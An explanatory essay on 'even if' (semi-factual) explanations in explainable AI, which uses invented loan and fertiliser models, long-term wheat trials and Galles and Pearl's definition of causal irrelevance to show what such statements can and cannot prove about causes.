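# What "even if" explanations show about causal structure in models

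## "Even if" explanations and causal models: the basics

Researchers in explainable AI try to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Most of the explanations they study describe what would have changed an output. A smaller group describes what would have left it unchanged, usually in a sentence that begins with "even if". In *Even If Explanations*, a survey of this smaller group, Aryal and Keane (2023) imagine a farmer who is told that "even if you doubled your fertiliser use, your yield would not increase". They give the reason as "soil factors", without elaborating. They present the sentence as a way to convey part of a causal model, which is a representation of what causes what. The farmer presumably becomes less inclined to see fertiliser as a way to increase the harvest.

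Such a sentence is called a semi-factual. It states that the outcome would have been the same even if a named input had been different. That input, here the amount of fertiliser, is called the key feature. In explainable AI, a counterfactual instead states that the outcome would have been different if a named input had been different. Philosophers use "counterfactual" more broadly, for almost any claim about what would happen if something were so, and for them a semi-factual is one kind of counterfactual.

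### One refused loan, two explanations

Aryal and Keane use the common example of a customer whose loan application a bank has turned down. The counterfactual is that the bank would have approved a loan with a shorter term. The semi-factual is that the bank would still have refused if the customer's stated income had been twice as high. Both can be true of the same application because one changes the loan's term and the other changes the customer's stated income.

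A counterfactual and a semi-factual cannot both be true if they make the same change to the same case. *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Kenny and Keane, 2020) illustrates the pair with a slightly smaller loan. The counterfactual is "you would have been accepted", and the semi-factual is "you still would have been refused". The lender's model determines which is true for a given applicant and amount, although the paper presents them as two styles of explanation.

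The two also differ in how large a change people want. A good counterfactual changes as little as possible, since the customer has to act on it, while a good semi-factual changes the key feature as much as possible, because "even if you trebled your income" is more convincing than "even if you doubled it". Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) note in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that semi-factuals have no universally accepted formal definition, and that researchers have to trade off making a large change against changing few inputs. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) give a recent and fairly typical definition, which compares the actual case with an imagined one and has four requirements: the model makes the same prediction for both, the two differ on the key feature, they are close on every other feature, and the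 imagined case could plausibly turn up in the data.

### Scores, decisions and the boundary between them

A predictive model is a function that takes the features of a case, such as the size of a loan and the applicant's credit rating, and computes a number called the score. Comparing the score with a threshold gives the decision, which is a category such as "approve" or "refuse".

Aryal and Keane's 2026 paper has three applicants who can make this concrete. John has a credit rating of 700, asks for $17,000 and gets it. Mark has a rating of 550, asks for $20,000 and gets it too; he could have had $65,000, though not $70,000. Mary has a rating of 300, asks for $70,000 and gets nothing. The paper contains no formula for the bank's model, but here is an invented one that fits all these facts, with R for the rating and A for the amount in thousands of dollars:

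score = R − 3.5 × A, and the bank approves if the score is at least 310.

Mary's score is 300 − 245 = 55, which is too low. If she had asked for only $10,000, her score would have been 300 − 35 = 265, still too low. So "even if you had asked for $10,000, the bank would have refused" is a true semi-factual about Mary. If her rating had been 555, her score for the original loan would have been exactly 310 and the bank would have approved it. This is a true counterfactual about the same refusal.

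The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. Under this rule, it is the line R − 3.5 × A = 310 on a chart of rating against amount. A counterfactual moves an applicant across the line, while a semi-factual moves the applicant, perhaps a long way, without crossing it.

The smaller loan would have raised Mary's score by 210 points without changing the bank's decision. If Mark asks for $70,000, his score is 305 and the bank refuses, but if he asks for $68,000, his score is 312 and the bank approves. The formula gives the loan amount the same weight for both of them, so the effect on the decision differs only because their scores are at different distances from the approval threshold.

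In the 2026 paper, Aryal and Keane introduce the two kinds of explanation with a single refused loan of $70,000. They say that a request for $68,000 would have succeeded and that a request for $10,000 would still have failed. No sensible bank would treat one customer both ways, because it would be granting the larger loan and refusing the smaller one. Under the invented rule, the statements are true of different customers, the first of someone with Mark's rating and the second of someone with Mary's.

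### Causal models and interventions

Everything so far concerns a function from inputs to a decision. The farmer's sentence is about soil and crops, and for that one needs a way to write down causes in the world. The usual tool is a structural causal model: a set of equations, one for each variable, which fix its value from its direct causes and from background conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. Trimmed down, the grill has two variables, the position of the knob K (from 0 for off to 3 for high) and the height of the flame F on the same scale. There is one background condition G, which is 1 if someone has connected the gas and 0 if not. The equation for the flame is

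F = G × K.

With the gas connected and the knob on high, the flame is high.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves all the other equations unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this is do(X = x). Turning the knob down from high to low is do(K = 1), and the equation then gives a low flame. With the knob on high, someone could instead set the flame directly by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it, which is do(F = 1). This overrides the equation for the flame. The knob stays on high because a structural equation runs only from cause to effect, whereas in ordinary algebra one could work backwards from F = 1 to K = 1.

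Now suppose the gas is not connected, so G is 0 and F is 0 at every knob position. "Even if you had turned the knob to high, there would have been no flame" is then true, and the same holds for any other position. The knob is still a direct cause of the flame in this model, because one variable is a direct cause of another if intervening on it would make a difference under some setting of all the other variables. Here, turning the knob would make a difference if the gas were connected. The farmer may be in a similar position, with poor soil in place of the missing gas.

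### Other things being equal

Every "what if" question leaves most of the world unmentioned, and the hearer has to assume that it stays the same. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1947 that this assumption, usually phrased as "other things being equal" or *ceteris paribus*, is hard to spell out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) retells his problem with a match that nobody strikes. If someone had struck it, it would have lit, provided that there was oxygen and the match was dry. But we can't hold all the actual facts fixed, because one of them is that the match did not light.

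In a structural causal model, an intervention replaces the equation for the variable it sets. The background conditions and all other equations stay the same, while downstream variables can change. People who probe a predictive model often just change one input and keep all the others at their recorded values. The two procedures can give different results when one input depends on another.

An applicant earns $60,000 a year and pays $18,000 of it towards debts, so the ratio of debt payments to income is 0.30. Would the bank still approve the loan if the income were halved? Someone who changes the income to $30,000 but leaves the ratio at 0.30 may well see an approval. A real person with that income and those debts would have a ratio of 0.60, and the bank may refuse. Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, use this dependence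 of the ratio on income to argue for causal models in "even if" explanations. Their method treats an action as an intervention on a person's features, uses a structural causal model to update the dependent features, and requires that the resulting person stay on the favourable side of the threshold. They describe this as the first causal formalisation of semi-factuals. When every feature can change independently of the rest, the method gives the same answer as changing one input directly.

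Most work skips this step. Artelt and colleagues point out that the standard definition of a counterfactual explanation (the smallest or easiest change to the input that yields the desired output) contains no causal mechanisms. They add that a separate branch of research does include causal models, but that in practice the causal model is often unknown, and someone has to estimate it from data or write it down with the help of experts.

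### Where the idea comes from

Goodman's 1947 paper is also an early source on semi-factuals, and philosophers have since argued over whether they differ from counterfactuals. The idea appeared in AI under another name, in *Explanation oriented retrieval* (2004) by Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues. They worked on case-based systems, which support a prediction by pointing to a similar past case. They observed that the most similar case may not be the best one to show, because a case between the present one and the decision boundary is more convincing. If the advice is to discharge a patient with a moderate temperature, it helps more to hear of a past patient who was discharged with a much higher one. This is an *a fortiori* argument: if the harder case went this way, the easier one surely should. Kenny and Keane later connected this work to the older research on semi-factuals and applied it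 to image recognition. Their program alters a handwritten 9 until its open loop looks rather like a 4, but stops before the classifier's answer changes.

### What a good semi-factual should do to the hearer's beliefs

Aryal and Keane's 2023 survey lists requirements for a good semi-factual, two of which concern causes. First, people who accept the explanation should change their view of the key feature's causal role. They may update, refine or eliminate a cause. Second, the explanation should not mislead them. The key feature should not be a proxy for another variable, the claim should be robust, and the imagined change should respect the way causes work in the domain. Other things should also be equal, "verifiably so", by which Aryal and Keane mean that the unchanged outcome should not depend on subtle interactions with other variables. They call this a high bar and are unsure whether any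 method of the time fully met it.

Their own farmer example is hard to reconcile with that last demand. The yield stays flat because of the soil, and more fertiliser might well raise it on better soil, so the sentence does depend on an interaction between the two, though it is hard to say whether the interaction is subtle. By 2026 Aryal and Keane had changed their view, and they now write that semi-factuals, unlike counterfactuals, do not seem to assume that other things are equal. Instead, they write, semi-factuals lead people to wonder which hidden features affect the outcome. For example, a customer told that they would have been refused even $10,000 starts to think about age, income or credit history.

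The shift is smaller than it sounds, because their 2026 definition still keeps the other features close to their actual values. The comparison behind the sentence is therefore much the same. But they no longer assume that the hearer can ignore those features, so they name the one that matters, as in telling Mark that he could borrow $65,000 because his credit rating is fair. Similarly, "because of soil factors" names the relevant feature for the farmer and allows for the possibility that fertiliser works elsewhere, or would work here if the soil were better.

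Aryal (2024) writes in *Semi-factual Explanations in AI* that people who hear that even a doubled income would not get them the loan are more likely to think that income is not causally important. A simple account of causation that the philosopher David Lewis developed in the 1970s supports this inference. On that account, one event causes another if and only if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy shatters a window with a rock while Billy ties his shoes. The window would have shattered even if Billy had not tied his shoes, so tying them did not cause it to shatter.

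Philosophers now generally agree that the simple account needs refinement, although its reasoning is hard to fault in Billy's case. Mary's loan is a reason for caution about models too, because a 210-point change did not alter the decision. When does the fact that the outcome would have been the same justify concluding that a feature does not matter?

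## The fertiliser example worked out

Aryal and Keane attach no figures to their farmer, so here are some invented ones. Suppose that the yield on one field follows the equation

Y = min(2 + 0.03 × N, W).

Y is the yield in tonnes per hectare, N is the nitrogen fertiliser in kilograms per hectare, and "min" picks the smaller of the two quantities in brackets. The first quantity is the yield that the nitrogen can support: 2 tonnes from the soil's own supply, plus 30 kilograms of grain for every kilogram of nitrogen added. W is a cap on the yield due to the soil, which may be too acidic for roots to grow well. The farmer applies 120 kilograms and the cap is 5 tonnes. The nitrogen could support 5.6 tonnes, but the cap limits the harvest to 5.

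Doubling the fertiliser is the intervention do(N = 240). It raises the first quantity to 9.2 tonnes but doesn't change the cap, so the harvest is still 5 tonnes and the farmer's sentence is true. Halving the fertiliser, do(N = 60), reduces the harvest to 3.8 tonnes, because 60 kilograms support only that much, which is below the cap.

Now suppose the farmer spreads lime, which makes the soil less acid and raises the cap to 8 tonnes. With 120 kilograms of nitrogen, the yield is then 5.6 tonnes, because nitrogen now limits it. If the farmer also doubles the nitrogen, the yield rises by 2.4 tonnes to 8, whereas the same doubling added nothing on the acid soil.

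The untreated field's yield is on a plateau, which begins at 100 kilograms of nitrogen, where 2 + 0.03 × N reaches 5. Nitrogen is causally inert (it makes no difference to the yield) only from 100 kilograms upwards, and only while the soil stays as it is. If the field is limed, the plateau begins at 200 kilograms.

### Two fields and one sentence

A neighbour's field follows a simpler equation, Y = W, with no nitrogen in it. The cap there is also 5 tonnes, lime would also raise it to 8, and the neighbour also applies 120 kilograms of nitrogen. These are the yields on the two fields, in tonnes per hectare:

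| Change | First field | Neighbour's field |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Double the nitrogen | 5 | 5 |
| Halve the nitrogen | 3.8 | 5 |
| Use no nitrogen | 2 | 5 |
| Lime the soil | 5.6 | 8 |
| Lime the soil and double the nitrogen | 8 | 8 |

"Even if you doubled your fertiliser use, your yield would not increase" is true of both fields, so nobody can tell from it which field they have. Ten times the nitrogen would also leave both yields at 5, so a stronger version of the statement doesn't help. Adding "because of soil factors" doesn't help either, since the soil sets the yield on both fields.

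To tell the fields apart, we have to ask about much less nitrogen or about better soil. "If you had halved your fertiliser, your yield would have fallen" is true only of the first field. "Even if you had used no fertiliser, your yield would have been the same" is true only of the neighbour's. This second sentence is also a semi-factual, so the farmer's sentence fails to distinguish the fields because of the direction of the change, not because of the words "even if". The change also has to be big enough, because a cut from 120 to 100 kilograms would leave both fields at 5 tonnes.

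"If only you had limed the soil, your yield would have been higher" is true of both fields, though the gain is 0.6 tonnes on one and 3 tonnes on the other. Distinguishing them requires a statement about lime and nitrogen together. "If only you had limed the soil, doubling your fertiliser would have raised your yield" is true of the first field but false of the neighbour's.

### The law of the minimum and the response curve

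The first equation expresses what agronomists call the law of the minimum. Growth depends on whichever resource is scarcest relative to the crop's needs, and adding more of anything else has no effect until that shortage is made up. Carl Sprengel, a German agronomist, proposed the law in the 1820s, and the chemist Justus von Liebig later made it famous. On a graph of yield against nitrogen, it produces a straight line that rises and then goes flat, which agronomists call a linear-plateau response curve.

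To find the turning point, researchers put different amounts of nitrogen on neighbouring plots, treat the plots alike in every other way and weigh the grain. On the invented field, plots with 0, 60, 120 and 180 kilograms would yield 2, 3.8, 5 and 5 tonnes. A straight line through the first two results reaches the plateau set by the last two at 100 kilograms, although no plot received that amount. Real yields scatter, so researchers use a computer to find the slope, plateau and turning point that minimise the sum of squared errors.

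The answer depends partly on the shape of curve that the researchers choose. Poulton, Johnston and colleagues, in *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK*, use a smooth one:

Y = A + B × R^N + C × N.

R lies between 0 and 1, so the middle term shrinks towards zero as N grows. The curve climbs steeply at first and then bends towards a straight line, which may slope slightly up or down. When they fitted it to 17 years of yields from a wheat variety called Hereward, it was still rising slowly at the highest rate in the trial. It turned down only at a rate far above any they would recommend to a farmer, so they report the maximum yield but not the nitrogen needed to reach it. A linear-plateau curve fitted to the same data would have stopped rising at a definite rate, because its shape guarantees a plateau. In practice, "your yield would not increase" may mean that it would increase by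 too little to pay for the fertiliser.

### Doubling nitrogen at Broadbalk

Those yields come from Broadbalk, a field at Rothamsted in southern England where John Bennet Lawes and Joseph Henry Gilbert began a wheat experiment in 1843. It is the oldest continuing field experiment in the world. Long strips of land receive different combinations of nutrients, and most strips have kept roughly the same treatment for decades. By 1843 Liebig was asserting that crops could get enough nitrogen from the air, and the early yields from increasing amounts of nitrogen fertiliser helped to refute him.

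One section of the field grows wheat every year and has had no summer fungicide since 1985. Poulton and colleagues report these average yields there, in tonnes per hectare, on strips that also received phosphorus, potassium and magnesium:

| Nitrogen (kg per hectare) | 0 | 48 | 96 | 144 | 192 | 240 | 288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brimstone wheat, 1985–90 | 1.49 | 3.71 | 5.29 | 6.26 | 6.05 | 5.93 | 6.25 |
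| Hereward wheat, 1996–2000 | 1.13 | 3.00 | 4.73 | 5.77 | 6.77 | 6.93 | 7.34 |

The Brimstone row looks much like the invented field. The yields at 144 and 288 kilograms differ by a hundredth of a tonne, so a farmer who used 144 could truthfully have been told that doubling it would not help, and one who used 288 that halving it would do no harm. But halving 144 would have lowered the yield substantially. It gives 72 kilograms, which falls between rates that yielded 3.71 and 5.29 tonnes.

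Hereward had no such plateau. On the same soil, going from 144 to 288 kilograms of nitrogen added more than one and a half tonnes to the yield. The variety and the years both differ between the rows, so the table can't show which of them caused the difference, but the soil alone did not determine the point at which nitrogen stopped raising the yield.

Broadbalk also has a case similar to the limed and unlimed field. One strip has long received nitrogen without phosphorus, potassium or magnesium. In 2001 the staff doubled its nitrogen from 96 to 192 kilograms. On the section without fungicide, Hereward averaged 2.44 tonnes on this strip in the five years before the change and 2.45 in 2005–12. In 2005–12, the strips with a long history of all three other nutrients yielded 4.34 tonnes with 96 kilograms of nitrogen and 6.33 with 192. Doubling the nitrogen therefore added about two tonnes where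 the other nutrients were plentiful and almost nothing where they were not.

Correcting one shortage can leave another limiting the yield. With 192 kilograms of nitrogen, the yield in 2005–12 was 2.45 tonnes with nothing else, 4.53 with phosphorus and magnesium, and 5.90 with phosphorus and potassium. Disease works in a similar way. Poulton and colleagues found that fungicide did little for wheat short of nitrogen or phosphorus and more for wheat with plenty of nitrogen.

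The law of the minimum is still a simplification. Where wheat was the second crop after a two-year break, the strip with nitrogen alone yielded more after the doubling, 3.83 tonnes in 2005–12 against 2.90 before. In the invented equation, the crop always needs more nitrogen to reach a higher cap, but on Broadbalk the first wheat after a break reached a maximum 2.6 tonnes above that of continuous wheat with 38 kilograms less nitrogen. A break reduces take-all, a root disease, and healthy roots presumably make better use of nitrogen. Lawes and Gilbert also set up the experiment long before anyone randomised or repeated treatments, which limits the statistical analysis, although the strips are large and most differences between them are far bigger than the standard errors of about half a tonne.

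### Fields that do not respond at all

On some African farms, even the first kilogram of fertiliser appears to do nothing. *Understanding variability in crop response to fertilizer and amendments in sub-Saharan Africa* (Kihara, Nziguheba and colleagues, 2016) reports trials in Kenya, Malawi, Mali, Nigeria and Tanzania. Each field had plots with no fertiliser, plots with nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium, and plots with only two of the three. Other plots received all three plus manure, lime or a mixture of further nutrients such as zinc and boron. On about a quarter of the 192 maize fields analysed, none of these treatments made much difference.

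The researchers divided these fields into two groups at a yield of 3 tonnes. Poor fields, where yields stayed below about 2 tonnes whatever anyone added, made up 21% of the total. Fertile fields, which yielded 4 to 5 tonnes with nothing added, made up 4%, and most of them were at a recently cleared site in Tanzania. "Even if you had used fertiliser, your yield would have been the same" is true of both groups, but a farmer with a fertile field mainly needs to keep it fertile, while a farmer with a poor field has a problem that fertiliser doesn't solve.

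The poor fields also complicate the comparison with the neighbour's field. If the cap in the first equation is 1.5 tonnes, the yield is 1.5 tonnes at every amount of nitrogen, including none, because the soil's own supply already supports 2. The yield would therefore be the same even with no fertiliser, which had seemed to be true only of the neighbour's field. But nitrogen is still in the poor field's equation, and it would affect the yield if the cap rose above 2 tonnes. Only a trial that also improves the soil can distinguish the two cases.

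Improving the soil is harder than the invented example makes it look. In these trials, 500 kilograms of lime per hectare significantly raised average yields at only one site, in Mali, where the crop was sorghum. The poor fields had the lowest levels of zinc, boron, copper and manganese, but adding extra nutrients, including zinc and boron, for one season did not restore them. Kihara and colleagues think restoring such land may take large amounts of manure for several years, which most smallholders cannot supply.

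How many fields count as unresponsive, and why, depends a good deal on definitions. *Fertilizer response and nitrogen use efficiency in African smallholder maize farms* puts the share of unresponsive maize soils at 14% in Kenya and 11% elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa, and classes 72% of these soils as fertile. In the trials of Kihara and colleagues, only about one in six unresponsive fields was fertile. Much of the gap probably comes from the yield used to separate fertile fields from poor ones, which is 1.125 tonnes in the first study and 3 tonnes in the second. A field that yields 2 tonnes with or without fertiliser would be classed as fertile in the first study and poor in the second.

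Whether a field responds to fertiliser can also depend on the season. *Assessing and understanding non-responsiveness of maize and soybean to fertilizer applications* (Roobroeck, Palm and colleagues, 2021) defines a maize field as unresponsive if fertiliser adds less than half a tonne. Over two seasons, 15% of trials in Kenya, 34% in the Democratic Republic of Congo, 14% in Tanzania and 55% in Nigeria were unresponsive. The researchers chose places with reports of poor response, so these figures don't represent whole countries. Some fields were unresponsive in one season and responsive in the other. A farmer who heard "even if you had used fertiliser" after the first harvest could have been badly misled about the second.

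### Drought, silt and aluminium in Ghana

The invented equation has a single cap, but on real farms many conditions affect what fertiliser does. In *Modeling and explaining fertilizer effect heterogeneity on maize yield in Ghana*, Kouame, Heuvelink and Bindraban combined 2,854 yields from randomised trials and matched fertilised plots with unfertilised ones. The difference within a pair ranged from a loss of 4.7 tonnes per hectare to a gain of 8.9, with a median gain of 1.3. The median gain was 2.8 tonnes in the Sudan Savannah, in the north, and 0.9 in the transition zone between forest and savannah.

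The big losses are probably due to other differences between neighbouring plots, which a single pair can't separate from the effect of fertiliser. Kouame and colleagues therefore also used a causal forest, a statistical method that repeatedly splits the plots by soil, weather and variety to find groups where the effect of fertiliser differs most. It estimated a positive effect for every plot that had received fertiliser, with an average of 1.9 tonnes. They also trained a second type of model to predict yields or yield gains, and it estimated a positive effect for more than 99% of plots. None of the models explained more than 38% of the variation in the measured gains, so they leave much about individual fields unexplained.

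Drought was the strongest influence in two of their three analyses. They measured it with the Palmer Drought Severity Index, on which lower numbers are drier. Values in the trials ranged from −6.3 (severe drought) to 1.9 (slightly moist). Fertiliser helped most when the index was above about −2, and moving from dry to moist conditions increased its effect by 0.4 to 1.6 tonnes, depending on the analysis. Less dissolved fertiliser reaches the roots in dry soil, so a drought can act like the cap W for one season.

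As the silt content rose from 9% to 30%, the gain from fertiliser fell by 0.2 to 1.4 tonnes. Kouame and colleagues suggest two reasons: silty soils may already supply more nutrients, or they may become waterlogged and deprive the roots of air. Either could explain a small response to fertiliser, so the response alone doesn't show whether a silty field is fertile or poor.

Their results for aluminium come closest to the story about lime. In acid soils, aluminium can stunt roots and tie up phosphorus. As soil aluminium rose from 36 to 221 milligrams per kilogram, the gain from fertiliser fell by 0.3 to 0.6 tonnes. Fertiliser had little or no effect where soil pH was below 6 and aluminium was above about 120 milligrams per kilogram, and had more effect where the soil was less acid and had less aluminium. Lime reduces both acidity and aluminium, so one would expect it to make fertiliser more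 effective.

That expectation goes beyond the data, however. The trials assigned fertiliser at random, so comparing plots with and without it gives good evidence about fertiliser. But Kouame and colleagues took the acidity and aluminium values from soil maps rather than assigning them, and acid places may differ from less acid ones in other ways that matter. Their main analysis also compared plots that received at least 45 kilograms of nitrogen with plots that received none, so it doesn't show where a given farmer is on the response curve.

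### Doubling and halving

In their 2026 paper, Aryal and Keane reverse the farmer's sentence to say that even if the farmer halved the fertiliser, the high yield would be the same. They present this as a gainful alternative, meaning one that leaves the person better off. The original sentence gives a farmer at most a reason not to buy more fertiliser, while the new one gives a reason to buy less, which saves money and keeps surplus nitrogen out of the water and the air.

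The statement about halving is also true in fewer cases. On the invented field, yield stops rising at 100 kilograms of fertiliser, so doubling is useless for anyone who already applies at least 100, but halving is harmless only for someone who applies at least 200. At 120 kilograms, the statement about doubling is true and the one about halving is false. A farmer who inferred the second from the first and halved the fertiliser would lose 1.2 tonnes per hectare. This farmer can cut at most 20 kilograms without reducing the yield.

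A farmer with the same field who applies 240 kilograms can safely halve that. But the farmer could not tell from the result whether nitrogen matters, because 120 kilograms is still on the plateau and the neighbour's field would give the same result.

Farmers on the North China Plain are often in that position. According to Liu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Crop production kept stable and sustainable with the decrease of nitrogen rate*, they typically apply 250 to 350 kilograms of nitrogen to summer maize and 300 to the winter wheat that follows, about 60% more than the recommended amount. The researchers grew both crops on the same land in Shandong Province for eight years at several rates:

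| Treatment | Maize (kg N per hectare) | Wheat (kg N per hectare) | Grain yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | 300 | 300 | No higher than with the moderate cut |
| Moderate cut | 185 | 240 | Equal to usual practice or higher |
| Deep cut | 129 | 168 | Lower than with the moderate cut in all but one year for each crop |

The moderate cut saved 175 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year, worth about $100 at the price Liu and colleagues use, $0.58 per kilogram. In four of the eight years, maize yielded more with the moderate cut than with the full 300 kilograms, so too much nitrogen may do some harm, which the invented equation leaves out.

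No treatment halved the rate exactly, which would have meant 150 kilograms for each crop. For wheat, 168 kilograms was already too little in nearly every year, so "even if you halved it" would have been false. For maize, 150 lies between a rate that was too low and one that was enough, so the trial doesn't show whether half would have sufficed.

Other Chinese trials mostly support cuts smaller than a half. In *Responses of Nitrogen Utilization and Apparent Nitrogen Loss to Different Control Measures*, a gain of 451 kilograms of grain per hectare accompanied a reduction of 21–24% from farmers' usual rate on the North China Plain. *Is there a nitrogen fertilizer threshold emitting less N2O* reports equal wheat yields at 229.5 and 270 kilograms of nitrogen. *Growth and yield of maize in response to reduced fertilizer application*, a two-year experiment in Jinan, included plots with half the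 normal fertiliser, but it endorses cuts of only 10–20%. *Fertilizing Nature* repeats a suggestion from elsewhere that China could cut nitrogen on wheat, maize and rice by 30–60% and keep current yields, because farmers were applying more than 600 kilograms per hectare.

The eight years in Shandong also show that a single season can mislead. In the first year, maize with only 129 kilograms of nitrogen yielded as much as maize with 185, and a farmer who stopped the experiment there would have concluded that the deep cut had not reduced yield. It did reduce it in every later year. On plots with no nitrogen fertiliser, maize fell short of the moderate treatment by 1.9 tonnes in 2009 and by 6.1 tonnes in 2016. The land had received about 200 kilograms of nitrogen per crop for the 23 years before the experiment, and the early crops were probably using some of the nitrogen left in the soil.

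## What "causally inert" means and what it takes to prove it

A farmer who halves the nitrogen because doubling it had no effect is wrongly assuming that no other amount would have an effect either. "Nitrogen makes no difference" can mean at least four things, and the invented fields include an example of each.

| Scope of the claim | The yield stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One other value in this case | At one other amount | The acid field at 240 kilograms instead of 120 |
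| A range of values in this case | At every amount in the range | The acid field from 100 kilograms upwards |
| Every value in this case | At every amount | A poor field whose soil caps the yield at 1.5 tonnes |
| Every value in every case | At every amount, whatever the soil and the season | The neighbour's field, whose equation contains no nitrogen |

Each claim in the table implies the ones above it, as long as the range includes the single value, but none of the ones below it. The farmer's claim is the narrowest, covering only 240 kilograms on this field in this season. It leaves open what other amounts would do, what would happen on other fields, and what would happen on this one if somebody changed the soil.

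For a predictive model, the last two gaps are the same. The model computes its decision only from its inputs, so another case is just a different set of values for the remaining features.

### Galles and Pearl's definition

The widest claim in the table has a standard definition, which comes from Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*. Write Y(x, s, u) for the value that Y takes under background conditions u when interventions set X to x and some other variables S to s. Then X is causally irrelevant to Y if

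Y(x, s, u) = Y(x′, s, u)

for every pair of values x and x′, every set of background conditions u, every choice of the other variables S, and every setting s of them. S can also be empty, in which case the other variables respond to X as they normally would. A fuller version of the definition keeps a further set of variables fixed throughout.

Nitrogen on the acid field fails this test because doubling it raises the yield once the farmer has limed the soil. Bonet (2001), in *A Calculus for Causal Relevance*, writes the same test as an equality between two functions of the background conditions, so a single exception violates it.

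The definition needs every setting of the other variables because one variable's influence may appear only when another is held fixed. Galles and Pearl show this with a small model in which V copies X, and Y keeps its usual value whenever X and V are equal. Changing X also changes V, so the two remain equal and Y never changes. The influence of X shows up only when changing X while holding V fixed.

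Another of their models bears on scores and decisions. X and a background condition U can each be 0 or 1, and

score = X + 2 × U, with the decision "yes" if the score is above 1.

When U is 0, the score is 0 or 1 and the decision is "no". When U is 1, the score is 2 or 3 and the decision is "yes". So X changes the score in every case, and the score determines the decision, but X never changes the decision and is therefore inert for it. Galles and Pearl use the model to show that causal relevance doesn't always pass along a chain.

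They also work out which claims of irrelevance follow from others. Suppose a rat's diet has no effect on a tumour while exercise stays constant, at any level, and exercise has no effect while diet stays constant. Then a change of diet that also makes the rat run more has no effect on the tumour either, because one can make the joint change in two steps, first the diet and then the exercise, and neither step affects the tumour.

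Under a weaker, probabilistic definition, X is irrelevant to Y if changing X never changes the probability of Y. A fertiliser that helped half of all fields and harmed the other half equally could meet this definition. Trials that compare average yields can support this weaker claim, but they can't show that no single field responds.

### Why one difference proves more than many ties

Galles and Pearl count X as a cause of Y if two values of X give different values of Y under at least one set of background conditions. One true counterfactual of this kind is therefore enough to prove that X is a cause of Y. If halving the nitrogen in a field would have cut the yield, nitrogen is a cause of yield, whatever happens in other fields.

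The counterfactual has to change only one feature. "You would have got the loan if you had asked for less and over a shorter term" proves that at least one of the two features matters, but perhaps not both. The counterfactual also has to be true. That is hard to check on a farm, because nobody can harvest the same field twice in one season with different amounts of nitrogen. It is easy to check with a model, because you can run it on both inputs.

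Semi-factuals don't add up in the same way. Say the farmer has tried amounts a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ on unchanging soil and has harvested 5 tonnes each time. The equation

Y = 5 + c × (N − a₁)² × (N − a₂)² × … × (N − aₙ)²

fits every one of those harvests, for any number c, and yet the yield varies with nitrogen everywhere else. No agronomist would believe it. But the reason for rejecting it is knowledge of how crops grow, which the list of harvests doesn't contain.

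If a model has a finite number of possible inputs, a complete list of semi-factuals can in principle prove that a feature is inert. Suppose a lender's model has ten yes-or-no features. The other nine have 2⁹ = 512 possible settings, so 512 semi-factuals about the tenth, one for each setting, would prove it inert. With thirty features, the proof would take about 537 million.

A single exception in such a list shows that the feature is not causally inert. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that every feature of a model is either necessary to the decision on at least one input or redundant on all of them. "Necessary" here means that the values of the other features don't guarantee the decision by themselves. So unless a feature is inert on every input, it has at least one true counterfactual, although finding it may take a long search.

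### Two endpoints and everything between them

Much less evidence will do if the outcome never reverses direction as the feature grows. Suppose that more nitrogen never lowers the yield, that two amounts a and b give equal yields, and that x is any amount between them. Then:

Y(a) ≤ Y(x) ≤ Y(b), because the yield never falls as nitrogen increases.
Y(a) = Y(b), so Y(x) must equal both.

The same argument works, with the signs reversed, for an outcome that never rises. Mathematicians call either kind of relationship monotonic. On the acid field, 120 and 240 kilograms both give 5 tonnes, so every amount between them does too. If plots with no nitrogen and plots with the most anyone would use gave the same yield, nitrogen would be inert across that whole range.

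Too much nitrogen can harm real crops, as it may have done to the maize in Shandong. A low amount and a high amount can then give the same yield on either side of a peak, and a farmer who compares only those two amounts will miss the peak.

The argument extends to several features at once. In *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, Marques-Silva and colleagues (2021) study models whose classes have an order, such as exam grades, and in which raising a feature never lowers the class. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes the resulting procedure. It keeps two altered copies of the input, one with the freed features at their lowest values and one with them at their highest. If the model puts both copies in the original class, every combination in between is also in that class, and the procedure can free another feature. If the classes differ, the most recently freed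 feature returns to its actual value.

The invented loan rule fits this pattern, with a larger loan counting as a worse value. The score was R − 3.5 × A, for a credit rating R and an amount A in thousands of dollars, and the bank approved at 310. Suppose that ratings run from 300 to 850 and loans from $1,000 to $100,000. These are the scores at the two extremes of the amount:

| Applicant | Rating | Score for $1,000 | Score for $100,000 | Effect of the amount |
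|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 700 | 696.5 | 350 | None: approved at any amount |
| Mark | 550 | 546.5 | 200 | Changes the decision |
| Mary | 300 | 296.5 | −50 | None: refused at any amount |

Because of monotonicity, two calculations per person are enough to cover every loan amount. They show that the amount is inert for the decision at every value in John's and Mary's cases, but not in Mark's. Other cases still need to be checked, because anyone who examined only John and Mary would wrongly conclude that the loan amount never affects the bank's decisions.

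*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls monotonicity the most important assumption behind computing explanations like these. The assumption suits credit scoring better than image recognition, where brightening one pixel may push the answer either way depending on the pixels around it.

### The probability that it would have happened anyway

Harvests depend on many things that nobody records, so on a real farm an "even if" claim is usually a matter of probability. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, consider a cause and an effect that are each either present or absent. They use a quantity that Pearl had defined the year before, the probability of necessity (PN). It is the probability that the effect would have been absent without the cause, given that both actually occurred:

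PN = P(no effect if the cause had been absent | cause and effect both present).

The probability that the effect would have occurred anyway is therefore 1 − PN. For a farmer who used fertiliser and had a good harvest, this is the probability that the harvest would have been good even if the farmer had used no fertiliser.

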